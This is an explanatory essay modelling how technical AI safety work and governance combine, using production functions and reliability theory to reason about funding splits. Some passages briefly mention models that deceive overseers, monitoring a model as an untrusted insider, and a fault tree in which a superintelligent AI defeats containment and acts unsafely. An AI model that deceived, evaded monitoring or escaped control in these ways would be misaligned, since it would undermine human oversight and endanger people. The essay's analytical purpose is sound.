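# Combining Technical AI Safety Work and Governance: Additive, Substitutable and Weakest-Link Models

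## The two kinds of work and the question of how they combine

People who try to lower the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe mostly do one of two kinds of work. Technical safety work is research and engineering that make AI systems safer or make their risks measurable. Governance work deals with the laws, standards, agreements and company decisions that shape how people develop and use AI. How the two combine is less settled. Their effects might add up, with each lowering the risk by the same amount regardless of the other. Strength in one might make up for weakness in the other. Or each might achieve little until the other is in place. Funders, governments and AI companies have to divide money and people between the two, and a sensible division depends on which description is closest to the truth.

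### The inputs and the output

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe technical safety work at length from the perspective of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, here a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.) One example is the dangerous capability evaluation, in which researchers give a model tasks that stand in for a harmful use and compare its score with a threshold. A low score supports the argument that the model cannot do that harm, and a high score means the developer needs safeguards. Another example is monitoring, in which a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) estimates the probability that each exchange with the model is harmful. The developer steps in when a user seems to be seeking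 a dangerous capability. Shah and colleagues would also monitor the model itself, as a security team monitors an employee it does not trust.

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, defined governance broadly as the field concerned with how people make decisions about AI, and which institutions and arrangements would help them decide well. A modest example is a law requiring AI companies to report incidents. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes such a law among the measures that might win a supermajority in the US Congress after the 2026 elections. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with compulsory testing and auditing of advanced models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts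 and Lawmakers Warn*, his proposal would let the government block models it considers unsafe.

Projects often include both kinds of work. In a post that Common Dreams reproduces, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (the effort to make a model behave as people intend). The delay is governance work because it is a company decision about how to develop AI, while the engineers' work on security and alignment during those weeks is technical. Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, which would take governance work to give them access and technical work to run their tests. Sometimes one person does both kinds of work in the same week, but it is usually possible to say which parts of a project are technical and which are governance.

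The output also needs a definition, because "catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. Shah and colleagues write about severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Dafoe's main concern was existential risk, meaning extinction or some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is a higher threshold. Either threshold can be used to ask how the two inputs combine, provided that it stays the same throughout a comparison. The output is then the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, compared with what it would be if nobody did either kind of work.

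### Production functions in words

Economists describe such a relationship with a production function, a rule that gives the output from each combination of inputs. Here it reads

y = f(T, G)

where T is the amount of technical safety work, G is the amount of governance work and y is the fall in the probability of catastrophe. The letter f covers everything in dispute, namely how the two amounts together bring about the result.

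A sewing workshop illustrates why the form of f matters. Eight workers sit at eight sewing machines. If the owner buys a ninth machine, nobody is free to run it, and the workshop makes no more shirts. The marginal value of an input is the extra output from a little more of it, with the other input at a stated level, so with eight workers the marginal value of a ninth machine is zero. If there were a ninth worker standing idle, the same machine would add a full day's sewing. The marginal value of a machine therefore depends on the number of workers. The cross effect is how much a little more of one input changes the marginal value of the other. It is positive between workers and machines, and economists call such inputs complements.

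Now suppose the owner buys an automatic machine that needs no operator, and customers order only forty shirts a day. Once the machine makes thirty-five of them, an extra worker can add at most five. More of one input has lowered the marginal value of the other, so the cross effect is negative and the two are substitutes. The extra worker adds little because orders are limited, and risk reduction is limited in a similar way, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. If the cross effect is zero, each input contributes the same amount regardless of how much of the other there is. The named forms that economists use, from the additive to the Leontief, differ mainly in how the cross effect behaves.

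A workshop owner can find f by changing the number of workers and the amount of equipment, then counting the shirts produced. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened and the experiment couldn't be run repeatedly under different budgets. Evidence about f has to come from arguments, mathematical models of AI development, and observations of how technical and governance work affect each other on smaller problems.

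### Failing without the other, succeeding instead of the other

Suppose a research group publishes a way to train models not to deceive the people who oversee them. The method slows training by weeks, and no company adopts it because each fears that a rival would use that time to get ahead. The models released to the public are then just as dangerous as before, so the research has not lowered the probability of catastrophe.

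Amodei's account of risk allows for this failure. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks good practice can spread without a law. He asks Anthropic's recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is an interested party describing his own company's influence, and he grants that commercial competition also works against good practice. But even on his account, publishing a method is only the first step. The method lowers risk when a company decides to use it, and governance work is the attempt to bring about such decisions through law, industry standards or efforts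 inside the company.

Governance work can also fail because the technical work it relies on hasn't been done. Suppose a legislature forbids companies to release a powerful model until a test has shown that people can keep it under control, but nobody yet knows how to build such a test. Officials might accept whatever evidence the companies produce, and the rule would then create paperwork without reducing risk. Or they might treat the missing test as a failed one, and the rule would then act as a ban on powerful models. That could lower the risk a good deal, though the legislators may not have intended a ban. The value of such a rule therefore depends on what happens by default when the science is missing.

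OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal from 30 November 2026, comes close to this case. In it, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards and for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. To measure capability, OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, with other evaluations, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values that OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. A regulator who wrote the limit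 into law on that basis would have no dependable way of telling which companies had crossed it.

In the opposite case, success on one side reduces how much is needed from the other. If every leading developer agreed to build nothing beyond a certain level of capability, and kept the agreement, safety researchers would need methods that work up to that level, and the much harder methods for stronger systems would become less urgent. Similarly, if researchers found a reliable way to align models that cost nothing and improved the product, companies would adopt it out of self-interest, and a law requiring it would change very little.

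That last method and the one that no developer adopted are both technical successes, but they differ in cost to the developer. The expensive method needs governance work before it does any good, while the free one makes some governance work unnecessary. Technical safety work may therefore not have a single cross effect with governance work, since some of it may be a complement and some a substitute.

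OpenAI's proposal contains a milder version of the opposite case. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits on capability as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows, but they do not expect technical progress to justify removing the limits completely. They argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

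### What "both are necessary" leaves open

In a 2020 essay on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe wrote that work on making AI safe and work on managing competition between its developers are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with him, later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. When the two kinds of work are substitutes, progress in either can reduce the burden on the other. He gave two examples of how they can complement each other. A better understanding of the strategic risks from competition could help researchers focus their safety work, and technical advances in verification, meaning ways for one party to check what another is doing with AI, could make international coordination easier. Dafoe covered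 this in only a few sentences and didn't explain how to tell when each relation holds or which matters more overall.

Later statements from the laboratories lean towards treating the two kinds of work as complements. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want effective governance to complement them, above all wider agreement on standards to keep competition from eroding safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention has time to keep up. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that by the start of December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

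Saying that "both are necessary" does not commit anyone to a particular form of f. It could mean that each input is worthless without the other, or that the two deal with different dangers. The paper by Shah and colleagues gives grounds for both an additive form and a complementary one. It leaves out structural risks, which are harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems with no single one at fault, partly because such risks often call for new norms or institutions. If governance work handled those risks while technical work handled misuse and misaligned models, their effects would roughly add up. But the paper also points out that techniques for aligning a model to any chosen target would let governments regulate models by loosely worded specifications, which makes the two kinds of work complements.

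The goal is also ambiguous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which covers technical research and deliberately excludes policy research, describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for the overall safety of AI. This claim is about what it takes to reach a standard of safety, so it is little help in estimating how much a given amount of work reduces risk, which is what a production function describes. Even if AI can't be made safe overall without technical work, governance work alone might still lower the probability of catastrophe from high to moderate.

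Lists have the same limitation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) matches catastrophic risks with several capacities that a well-prepared system should have, including safety research, adversarial testing and independent verification. Such a list is useful for finding gaps, but a country with excellent testing and no independent verification might be most of the way to safety or hardly any of the way, and we can't tell which without a view about f.

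Political disagreements are partly about the same point. Amodei and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas quoted by Common Dreams, both want more governance work, but they disagree about how much it can do by itself. Amodei wants to slow development so that technical work can catch up, so the value of the delay depends on the research done in the meantime. Casar wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". If the ban held, its benefit would not depend on any laboratory result.

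The difference matters in practice to someone dividing a budget. The table uses the example of two grants of equal size, one for technical safety work and one for governance work. Its figures show the fall in the probability of catastrophe in percentage points, and are illustrative, not estimates.

| How the grants combine | Technical grant alone | Governance grant alone | Both grants |
|---|---|---|---|
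| They add up | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| They are complements | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| They are substitutes | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A funder who can afford only one grant, and who knows that nobody else will pay for the other, should choose the technical grant in every row, whatever the form of f. The form matters once there is money for a second grant. After the technical grant, the governance grant adds one point if the effects are additive, four points if the two are complements, and nothing if they are substitutes, in which case the money should go elsewhere. The form also matters if another funder has already paid for the governance grant, because the technical grant then adds two points, five points or one point in the same three cases. The first two columns are the same in all three rows, so a funder could study each grant carefully by itself and still not know which row is correct. Judging one input with the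 other held fixed can therefore lead to errors in funding decisions.

Dafoe advised spreading the money across a broad portfolio because he was unsure about the nature of the problem. He thought that people who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence have reason to concentrate on the groups most likely to build it and on their safety expertise, while those who expect AI to act more like electricity, gradually changing economies and armies, have reason to spend more widely on institutions and social science. This argument from uncertainty would hold to some extent even if the two kinds of work were substitutes. An argument from complementarity would be stronger in one respect, because it would give even a funder who was certain about the nature of the problem a reason to pay for both.

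## Additive, substitutable and Leontief forms

Anyone who argues for funding both kinds of work because they are complements needs to specify exactly how they combine. Economists have a few formulas for combining inputs, which they mostly apply to workers and machines. Each formula below gives the risk reduction, Y, from an amount of technical safety work, T, and an amount of governance work, G. The example throughout is T = 4 and G = 1. The units are arbitrary (one unit might be a hundred person-years), and the results are illustrations, not estimates.

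### Adding the effects and adding the inputs

The separable form gives each input its own function and adds the results:

Y = f(T) + g(G)

Here f and g each give the contribution of one input, and either can have diminishing returns. Suppose f(T) = ½√T and g(G) = ½√G. Then T = 4 contributes 1 and G = 1 contributes 0.5, so Y = 1.5. A fifth unit of T adds 0.12. If another funder first doubles G, the fifth unit of T still adds 0.12, because G doesn't appear in f, and the cross effect is therefore zero everywhere. This form would suit two kinds of work that deal with separate dangers.

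The second form adds the inputs before applying any function:

Y = h(T + G)

In the substitutable form, Y = h(T + G), where h rises more and more slowly. Only the total matters, so T and G are perfect substitutes: a unit of one can always replace a unit of the other. If h is the square root and T + G = 5, then Y is about 2.24, and one more unit of either input adds 0.21. If a unit of G has already been added, the next unit of T adds only 0.20. The cross effect is negative everywhere, because adding to one input always reduces the gain from adding to the other. This form fits two ways of removing the same hazard, such as a dangerous ability that a developer could train out of a model or a regulator could keep off the market.

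People might say that the two kinds of work "add up" under either the additive or the substitutable form. Heavy spending by others on governance lowers the value of a technical grant under the substitutable form, but doesn't affect it under the additive form. The two forms are the same only when there are no diminishing returns, as in the simple average Y = ½T + ½G, which gives 2.5 in the example.

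### The CES family

The average is also one member of a family called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. As Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, recounts, Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it to economics in a 1961 paper on capital and labour. With equal weights on the two inputs, it reads

Y = (½T^ρ + ½G^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each input to the power ρ (rho), averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. With ρ = −1, the inputs 4 and 1 become ¼ and 1. Their average is 0.625, and its reciprocal, 1.6, is the harmonic mean of 4 and 1. Bergstrom points out in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* (2015) that all the CES functions economists use can be treated as weighted power means.

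Setting ρ = 1 gives the average immediately. Setting ρ = 0 doesn't work, because the formula would then divide by zero, but Y settles on a definite value as ρ gets close to zero. In the example it is 2.05 when ρ = 0.1 and 2.005 when ρ = 0.01. To find the limit, take the logarithm of both sides:

ln Y = ln(½T^ρ + ½G^ρ) / ρ

The top and bottom of the fraction both shrink to zero. Bergstrom applies L'Hôpital's rule, which says that the limit of such a fraction equals the limit of the ratio of the derivatives. The result is ½ ln T + ½ ln G, and therefore

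Y = √(TG)

This is the Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, and it gives 2 in the example. The general version is Y = T^α G^(1−α), where α is between zero and one.

At the other end, ρ can become a very large negative number. It helps to take the smaller input, G, outside the bracket:

Y = G × (½(T/G)^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

In the example T/G is 4, and 4 raised to a large negative power is almost nothing. That leaves G multiplied by ½^(1/ρ), which approaches one. Output is 1.07 when ρ = −10 and 1.007 when ρ = −100, and in the limit it equals the smaller input. This is the simplest Leontief form, Y = min(T, G). The general version is

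Y = min(T/a, G/b)

where each unit of output takes a units of technical work and b units of governance work. It is the limit of a CES function whose inputs are T/a and G/b. The weights of ½ have no influence on this limit, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would lead to the same minimum.

Bergstrom also states that a mean of this kind always rises with its power unless the inputs are equal. Output in the example therefore falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 as ρ goes from one towards minus infinity. If the same five units of work were split evenly, every member of the family would give 2.5, so the forms differ only in how much an imbalance reduces output.

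### Elasticity of substitution

The power ρ is hard to interpret by itself, so economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the inputs divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their marginal values, with output held constant. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*.

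In the CES form the marginal value of T is ½(Y/T)^(1−ρ), and the marginal value of G is ½(Y/G)^(1−ρ). Dividing the second by the first gives

marginal value of G / marginal value of T = (T/G)^(1−ρ)

A one per cent rise in T/G therefore raises the ratio of marginal values by about 1 − ρ per cent, so σ = 1/(1−ρ). With four times as much technical work as governance work, the next small amount of governance work is worth as much as the same amount of technical work if σ is infinite, four times as much if σ = 1, and sixteen times as much if σ = ½.

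The table shows the example under five members of the family. The third and fourth columns give the gain from one whole extra unit. That is a large step when G is only 1, so the ratios between the two columns differ somewhat from the ones just given. The last column gives the amount of T needed to keep output unchanged if G fell from 1 to 0.8.

| Form | Output at T = 4, G = 1 | Gain from one more T | Gain from one more G | T required if G falls to 0.8 |
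|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (ρ = 1, σ infinite) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| CES (ρ = ½, σ = 2) | 2.25 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 4.4 |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0, σ = 1) | 2 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 5 |
| CES (ρ = −1, σ = ½) | 1.6 | 0.07 | 1.07 | No amount is enough |
| Leontief (σ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | No amount is enough |

The last column shows most directly what σ means. Under the average, an extra 0.2 of technical work replaces the lost 0.2 of governance work, while under Cobb-Douglas it takes a whole unit. When σ = ½, no amount of technical work can replace it, because output in this version of the formula stays below 2G however large T becomes. With G = 0.8, that limit is 1.6, the output the funder was trying to keep.

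Any σ below one produces a ceiling of this kind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the ceiling for AI research itself, assuming L human researchers, unlimited computing power, and AI that can do a share α of the research. Research capacity then cannot exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)). If AI could do nine tenths of the research and σ were ½, the ceiling would be a hundred times what the humans could do alone. The ceiling may therefore be so high that it hardly matters in practice.

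When σ is above one, output has no ceiling and neither input is essential. With σ = 2, for example, four units of technical work and no governance work still give an output of 1. When σ is one or below, output is zero whenever either input is zero. Saying that each kind of work is worthless without the other therefore implies that σ is at most one. That is consistent with both Cobb-Douglas, where more technical work always helps a little, and Leontief, where it may not help at all.

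The gain from an extra unit of G is 1.07 when σ = ½ but only 1 in the Leontief form, so it does not keep growing as σ falls. When σ = ½, the surplus of technical work raises the gain from each extra unit of governance work, but in the Leontief form that surplus has no effect.

### Two meanings of "complement"

Economists use "complement" in at least two senses. In the older sense, which Stern (2008) traces to Pareto and Edgeworth in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, complements are inputs with a positive cross effect. Hicks later called these q-complements. The second sense depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Growiec and Muck, for example, call capital and labour gross complements if σ is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one. From here on, "complement" has the older sense.

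The row for σ = 2 shows how the two senses come apart. The inputs are gross substitutes, yet a fifth unit of T adds 0.37 when G is 1 and 0.42 when G is 2, so the cross effect is positive. Hicks gave a formula that explains this for any production function with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles the output:

cross effect = (marginal value of T × marginal value of G) / (σ × Y)

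Everything on the right-hand side is positive, so the cross effect is positive for every finite σ, though it is small when σ is high.

A negative cross effect therefore needs diminishing returns to the two inputs together. Suppose that doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^k, where k is the returns to scale. The CES form becomes

Y = (½T^ρ + ½G^ρ)^(k/ρ)

and its cross effect has the same sign as

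k − 1 + 1/σ

The term 1/σ measures how hard it is to substitute one input for the other, and the harder this is, the more the inputs tend to be complements. The term k − 1 is negative when returns diminish, because spending more on either input then uses up opportunities the other would have used. The cross effect is positive exactly when k is greater than 1 − 1/σ.

For example, when σ = 2, the threshold is ½. If k is also ½, the outer power is one and the formula becomes ½√T + ½√G, the separable form from the beginning, with a cross effect of zero. If k = ¼, the fifth unit of T adds 0.047 when G is 1 and 0.044 when G is 2, so the inputs are substitutes. The elasticity of substitution is 2 in both cases. When σ is below one, the threshold is negative, so a CES function with any positive k has a positive cross effect.

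For k below one, the same condition says that σ must be less than 1/(1−k), which can be well above one. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) has a similar threshold in its model of an ageing economy where AI replaces workers in some tasks. Better AI still raises the marginal product of labour if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is below a certain value, which Yango puts well above standard empirical estimates. Likewise, a technical method might make some inspections unnecessary and still raise the value of governance work as a whole.

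The cross effect is the right measure for a funder who wants to know whether the next technical grant will achieve more or less once somebody else has paid for governance work, because the answer depends on diminishing returns as well as on substitution. Broer (2004), in *The Elasticities of Complementarity and Substitution*, derives the expression k − 1 + 1/σ for firms but treats the presence of k as a defect. He studies how the supply of workers or machines changes their prices. When returns to scale are increasing, new firms enter the market, and a measure that ignores them gives the wrong answer, so he proposes one that depends on σ alone.

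Changing the scale used for output can also change the cross effect, but it leaves σ the same. If g is any increasing function, σ is the same for g(Y) as for Y, a result that the University of Oslo's *Elasticities as differentials; the elasticity of substitution* sets as an exercise. Replacing Y with g(Y) multiplies both marginal values by the slope of g, so their ratio does not change. The cross effect, however, can disappear. The logarithm of √(TG) is ½ ln T + ½ ln G, so measuring output in logarithms turns a multiplicative form into a separable one. Stern says that Hicks and Allen wanted to stop defining complements by the cross effect partly for this reason. They were thinking about consumers, whose satisfaction economists can rank but cannot measure in units. A fall in the probability of catastrophe can be measured in percentage points, so its cross effect has a definite sign. A safety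 score from one to ten has no such units, and a cross effect calculated from it would mean very little.

Probability also has an upper limit, which any formula with constant returns eventually exceeds. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and falls by 10 × (1 − e^(−Y)) percentage points, so that each extra unit of Y removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Let Y be √(TG). At T = 4 and G = 1, a fifth unit of technical work lowers the risk by 0.28 percentage points. If G is 2, it lowers the risk by only 0.17 points, because there is less risk left to remove. The two inputs are now substitutes, even though Y is multiplicative and σ is one. With a tenth as much of each input (T = 0.4 and G = 0.1), an extra 0.1 of technical work lowers the risk by 0.19 points, and doubling G raises that to 0.25 points. Under the same function, the two kinds of work can therefore be complements while both are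 scarce and substitutes once most of the risk has gone.

### What the Leontief form claims

The sewing workshop is roughly a Leontief case, because workers and machines are only useful there in pairs. In the formula min(T/a, G/b), the workshop has a and b both equal to one, and whichever side is smaller is the binding input. (Weakest-link cases also use a minimum, taken over developers or countries instead of over kinds of work.)

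Applying the Leontief form to AI risk means making the strong assumptions that there is one correct proportion between technical and governance work and that any work beyond that proportion has no value. With T = 4, G = 1 and a one-to-one proportion, output stays at 1 whether T rises to 40 or falls to 1. Anyone who thinks governance is the binding input in this strict sense must accept that closing down three quarters of technical safety research would not raise the risk of catastrophe. Few people who call governance the bottleneck would agree. They probably mean that governance work is worth much more at the margin, which is also true in the Cobb-Douglas row of the table.

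The Leontief form is plausible for narrow tasks. If a law requires a safety test that nobody can yet build, hiring more inspectors achieves nothing. Even then, some substitution is usually possible. Officials could use a cruder test and set the pass mark far higher, blocking some safe models in order to catch the dangerous ones. The extra governance work would make up for missing science, but blocking safe models is a considerable drawback. An elasticity of substitution of 0.1 or 0.2 would describe this better than zero.

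A portfolio is also less rigid than any one of its projects. Suppose two projects each need inputs in fixed proportions. Building evaluations for a single rule takes four units of technical work for every unit of governance work, and running an incident-reporting system takes the reverse. Each complete set of inputs lowers the risk by one unit. With five units of each kind of work, a funder can complete one set for each project, lowering the risk by two units. If the funder replaces one unit of governance work with one of technical work, they can do a third more of the first project and a third less of the second, and the risk still falls by two units. Although both projects are strictly Leontief, the total reduction depends only on the sum of the two inputs, as long as neither exceeds four times the other. This assumes that funders can scale projects up and down smoothly and that the projects'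 benefits add together.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how firms automate jobs with AI, shows that the Leontief production functions of many different firms can combine into a CES function for the whole economy. This holds only if the firms differ in particular ways, so it does not prove that substitution is easy in the aggregate. But it does mean that even many examples of single projects failing for lack of one input cannot establish that the whole field has a σ of zero.

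The choice of units can matter as much as the choice of level. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted CES functions with researchers and computing power as inputs to AI research at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of the two inputs changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages, and estimated σ at 2.58, which means the inputs substitute easily for each other. They then measured the second input by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Those models had grown so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate dropped to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief value.

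Whitfill and Wu are cautious about both results. They had no direct figures for research computing and assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, so their second model in effect holds the number of experiments constant. The data on technical safety work and governance work are far worse, because neither has a market price or an agreed unit. Measuring governance work by the number of people employed could easily give a different elasticity from measuring it by the number of rules regulators enforce.

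### Products and budgets

The word "multiplicative" causes a similar confusion. People sometimes say that technical and governance work multiply each other, and take this to mean that the weaker one determines the result. That is true of the Leontief form but not of the Cobb-Douglas form. In both, output is zero if either input is zero, as it is when one multiplies the probabilities of two independent successes, but the two forms otherwise behave quite differently. A ten per cent increase in technical work raises output by almost five per cent under √(TG), however plentiful technical work already is, but has no effect under the minimum if technical work is already plentiful.

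A plain product, Y = TG, is even further from the Leontief form. It is the square of √(TG), so its returns to scale are k = 2 and doubling both inputs multiplies output by four. At T = 4 and G = 1, one more unit of technical work raises output from 4 to 5, a large gain compared with those in the table. Increasing returns might hold for a while in a young field, but they can't continue when the output is a fall in probability.

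Neither the Cobb-Douglas nor the Leontief form implies that a funder should divide money equally. In the general Cobb-Douglas form, T^α G^(1−α), the funder should spend a share α of the budget on technical work, whatever the two kinds of work cost. The square-root version gives an equal split only because it sets α to ½. If α were 0.8 and a unit of each cost the same, T = 4 and G = 1 would be the best way to spend a budget of five. In the Leontief form, a and b determine the proportion. If each unit of risk reduction took four units of technical work and one of governance work, T = 4 and G = 1 would again be the best split.

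The best split of funding also depends on costs, and their effect varies with σ. Suppose a unit of governance work costs three times as much as a unit of technical work, and the two have equal weight in the CES form. In the Leontief case with a = b, the cheapest way to reach a given output puts 75% of the money into governance, because equal amounts of both are required. The share is 63% when σ = ½, 50% under Cobb-Douglas and 25% when σ = 2. Under the simple average it is zero, because technical work gives the same result at a third of the cost.

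## When both are needed and when either is enough

The CES and Leontief formulas describe how two inputs might combine, but not why technical safety work and governance work should combine in one way rather than another. One way to find a reason is to consider how each kind of work could fail. Suppose that technical work succeeds with probability p, that governance work succeeds with probability q, and that more funding for either raises its chance of success. For simplicity, this model treats success as all or nothing and assumes, for now, that the two succeed or fail independently.

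Sometimes averting a catastrophe takes both successes, as with the expensive training method that no company would adopt on its own. The probability of averting the catastrophe is then

P = pq

In other situations one success is enough, as with the dangerous ability that either a developer or a regulator could deal with. The catastrophe then happens only if both fail, which has probability (1−p)(1−q), so

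P = 1 − (1−p)(1−q) = p + q − pq

A small increase in p is worth q times its size if safety needs both successes, and 1−q times its size if either is enough. Better governance therefore makes technical work more valuable in one case and less valuable in the other. The cross effect is +1 when both are needed and −1 when either is enough. (P is the chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. If there was only a 10% chance of one to begin with, every gain would be a tenth as large, with the same sign.)

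Both formulas contain a product, so saying that the risks multiply doesn't show which one applies. Multiplying the chance that alignment research fails by the chance that regulation fails assumes that success in either would be enough. If safety needs both, we multiply their chances of success instead.

The table uses p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. These values are only illustrative, as are the other made-up figures in the examples below.

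| | P at the start | Gain from 0.1 more on p | Gain from 0.1 more on q | Gain from both increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Either is enough | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Governance, the weaker input, has priority if safety needs both inputs, while technical work, the stronger one, has priority if either is enough. The last column shows the cross effect, which is the gain from increasing both inputs together minus the sum of the gains from increasing each alone. It is +0.01 in the top row, where both are needed, and -0.01 in the bottom row, where either is enough.

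### Birnbaum's measure of importance

Engineers faced the same problem when deciding which part of a machine to improve. They call components "in series" if the machine works only when all of them work, and "in parallel" if one working component is enough. In 1969 the mathematician Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed measuring a component's importance by how fast the system's reliability rises with that component's reliability, with the other components held fixed. In our terms, this is the marginal value of p or q.

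Rausand shows in *Component Importance*, the slides for his reliability textbook, that Birnbaum's measure also equals the probability that a component is critical, so that the system works if the component works and fails if it fails. If safety needs both successes, governance is critical whenever technical work succeeds, and if either is enough, governance is critical whenever technical work fails. In the example, technical work succeeds half the time, so adding 0.1 to q adds 0.05 in both rows of the table. Governance succeeds only 20% of the time, so technical work is critical 20% of the time if safety needs both and 80% of the time if either is enough.

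The advice to back the stronger input in a parallel system applies to small steps of equal size. Rausand also describes improvement potential, the gain from making a component perfect. By that measure, the two inputs are equally important when either is enough, because perfecting either one raises P from 0.6 to 1. When safety needs both, perfecting governance adds 0.4 to P, while perfecting technical work adds 0.1.

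Equal steps may also have unequal costs. When either is enough, a step of 0.1 on q gives five eighths of the gain from the same step on p, so governance is still the better investment if its step costs less than five eighths as much. This is quite possible if few people have worked on governance and the easy opportunities remain.

### When nobody knows which case holds

Let w be the probability that safety needs both successes, and 1−w the probability that either is enough. Then

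P = w·pq + (1−w)(p + q − pq) = (1−w)(p + q) + (2w−1)pq

The cross effect is 2w − 1, which is 0.6 if w is 0.8 and −0.4 if w is 0.3. When w is one half, the last term disappears and P is the average of p and q. A funder who thinks the two cases are equally likely should therefore treat the inputs as additive, even though they are not additive in either case.

The same quantity determines which input to improve first. The marginal value of q minus that of p is (2w−1)(p−q), so the next small improvement should go to the weaker input when w is above one half and to the stronger one when w is below one half.

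There may also be situations where only one kind of work matters. For example, if companies would adopt a safety method out of self-interest, and governance work could not avert the catastrophe by itself, P equals p. These situations add nothing to the cross effect, so if safety needs both kinds of work with probability a, and either is enough with probability b, the cross effect is a − b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, it is positive even though safety needs both in only 30% of cases.

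For AI, w depends a good deal on what developers give up by using safe methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call this the safety tax. The tax is often a less capable system, and a technical method can fail because developers are unwilling to accept it. If it takes governance work to make them accept it, a high safety tax means a high w.

The need for both also depends on whether governance work is meant to buy time or to remove the danger outright. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on aligning the first human-level systems, recommends many overlapping tests for misalignment, followed by retraining whenever one finds a problem. It may be enough for one test to succeed. But the essay also says that alignment could prove slow and expensive, in which case competition and regulation would have to leave developers as much time as they need.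 Suppose there are six tests, each with an independent 50% chance of catching a misaligned model, and a 20% chance that developers have time to act on the result. At least one test catches the model 98.4% of the time, but the whole plan works only 19.7% of the time. A seventh test would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the plan's chance of working, while raising the chance of having enough time to 30% would add almost ten.

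There is an older case for a low w. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an accident. In theirs, six conditions must all hold before a superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe:

- it is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself;
- people build an AI that can start this process;
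- measures to contain it fail;
- attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

On this diagram, preventing any one of these prevents the catastrophe, so it would be enough for review boards to stop the dangerous project or for safety research to make the AI's goals safe. But Barrett and Baum add that a review board would have to judge a project's risk correctly, which could be difficult. If the board needs safety research to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, governance succeeds only with technical help, and w is higher than the diagram suggests.

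People may disagree about w partly because they define technical success differently. If success means that a working method exists, somebody still has to get developers to use it, and w is high. If it means that every relevant developer is using the method, no further governance work is needed and w looks low, but only because p now includes the governance work that led to adoption. A funder should use the same definition when estimating w and p.

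### Percentage points or proportions

In each of the two pure cases, the inputs become additive on a logarithmic scale, and the cross effect vanishes. When safety needs both successes, the scale is the log of the chance of safety, ln P = ln p + ln q, so raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases that chance by a fifth whatever q is. When either success is enough, the scale is the log of the remaining risk, ln(1−P) = ln(1−p) + ln(1−q), and the same increase in p cuts that risk by a fifth whatever q is.

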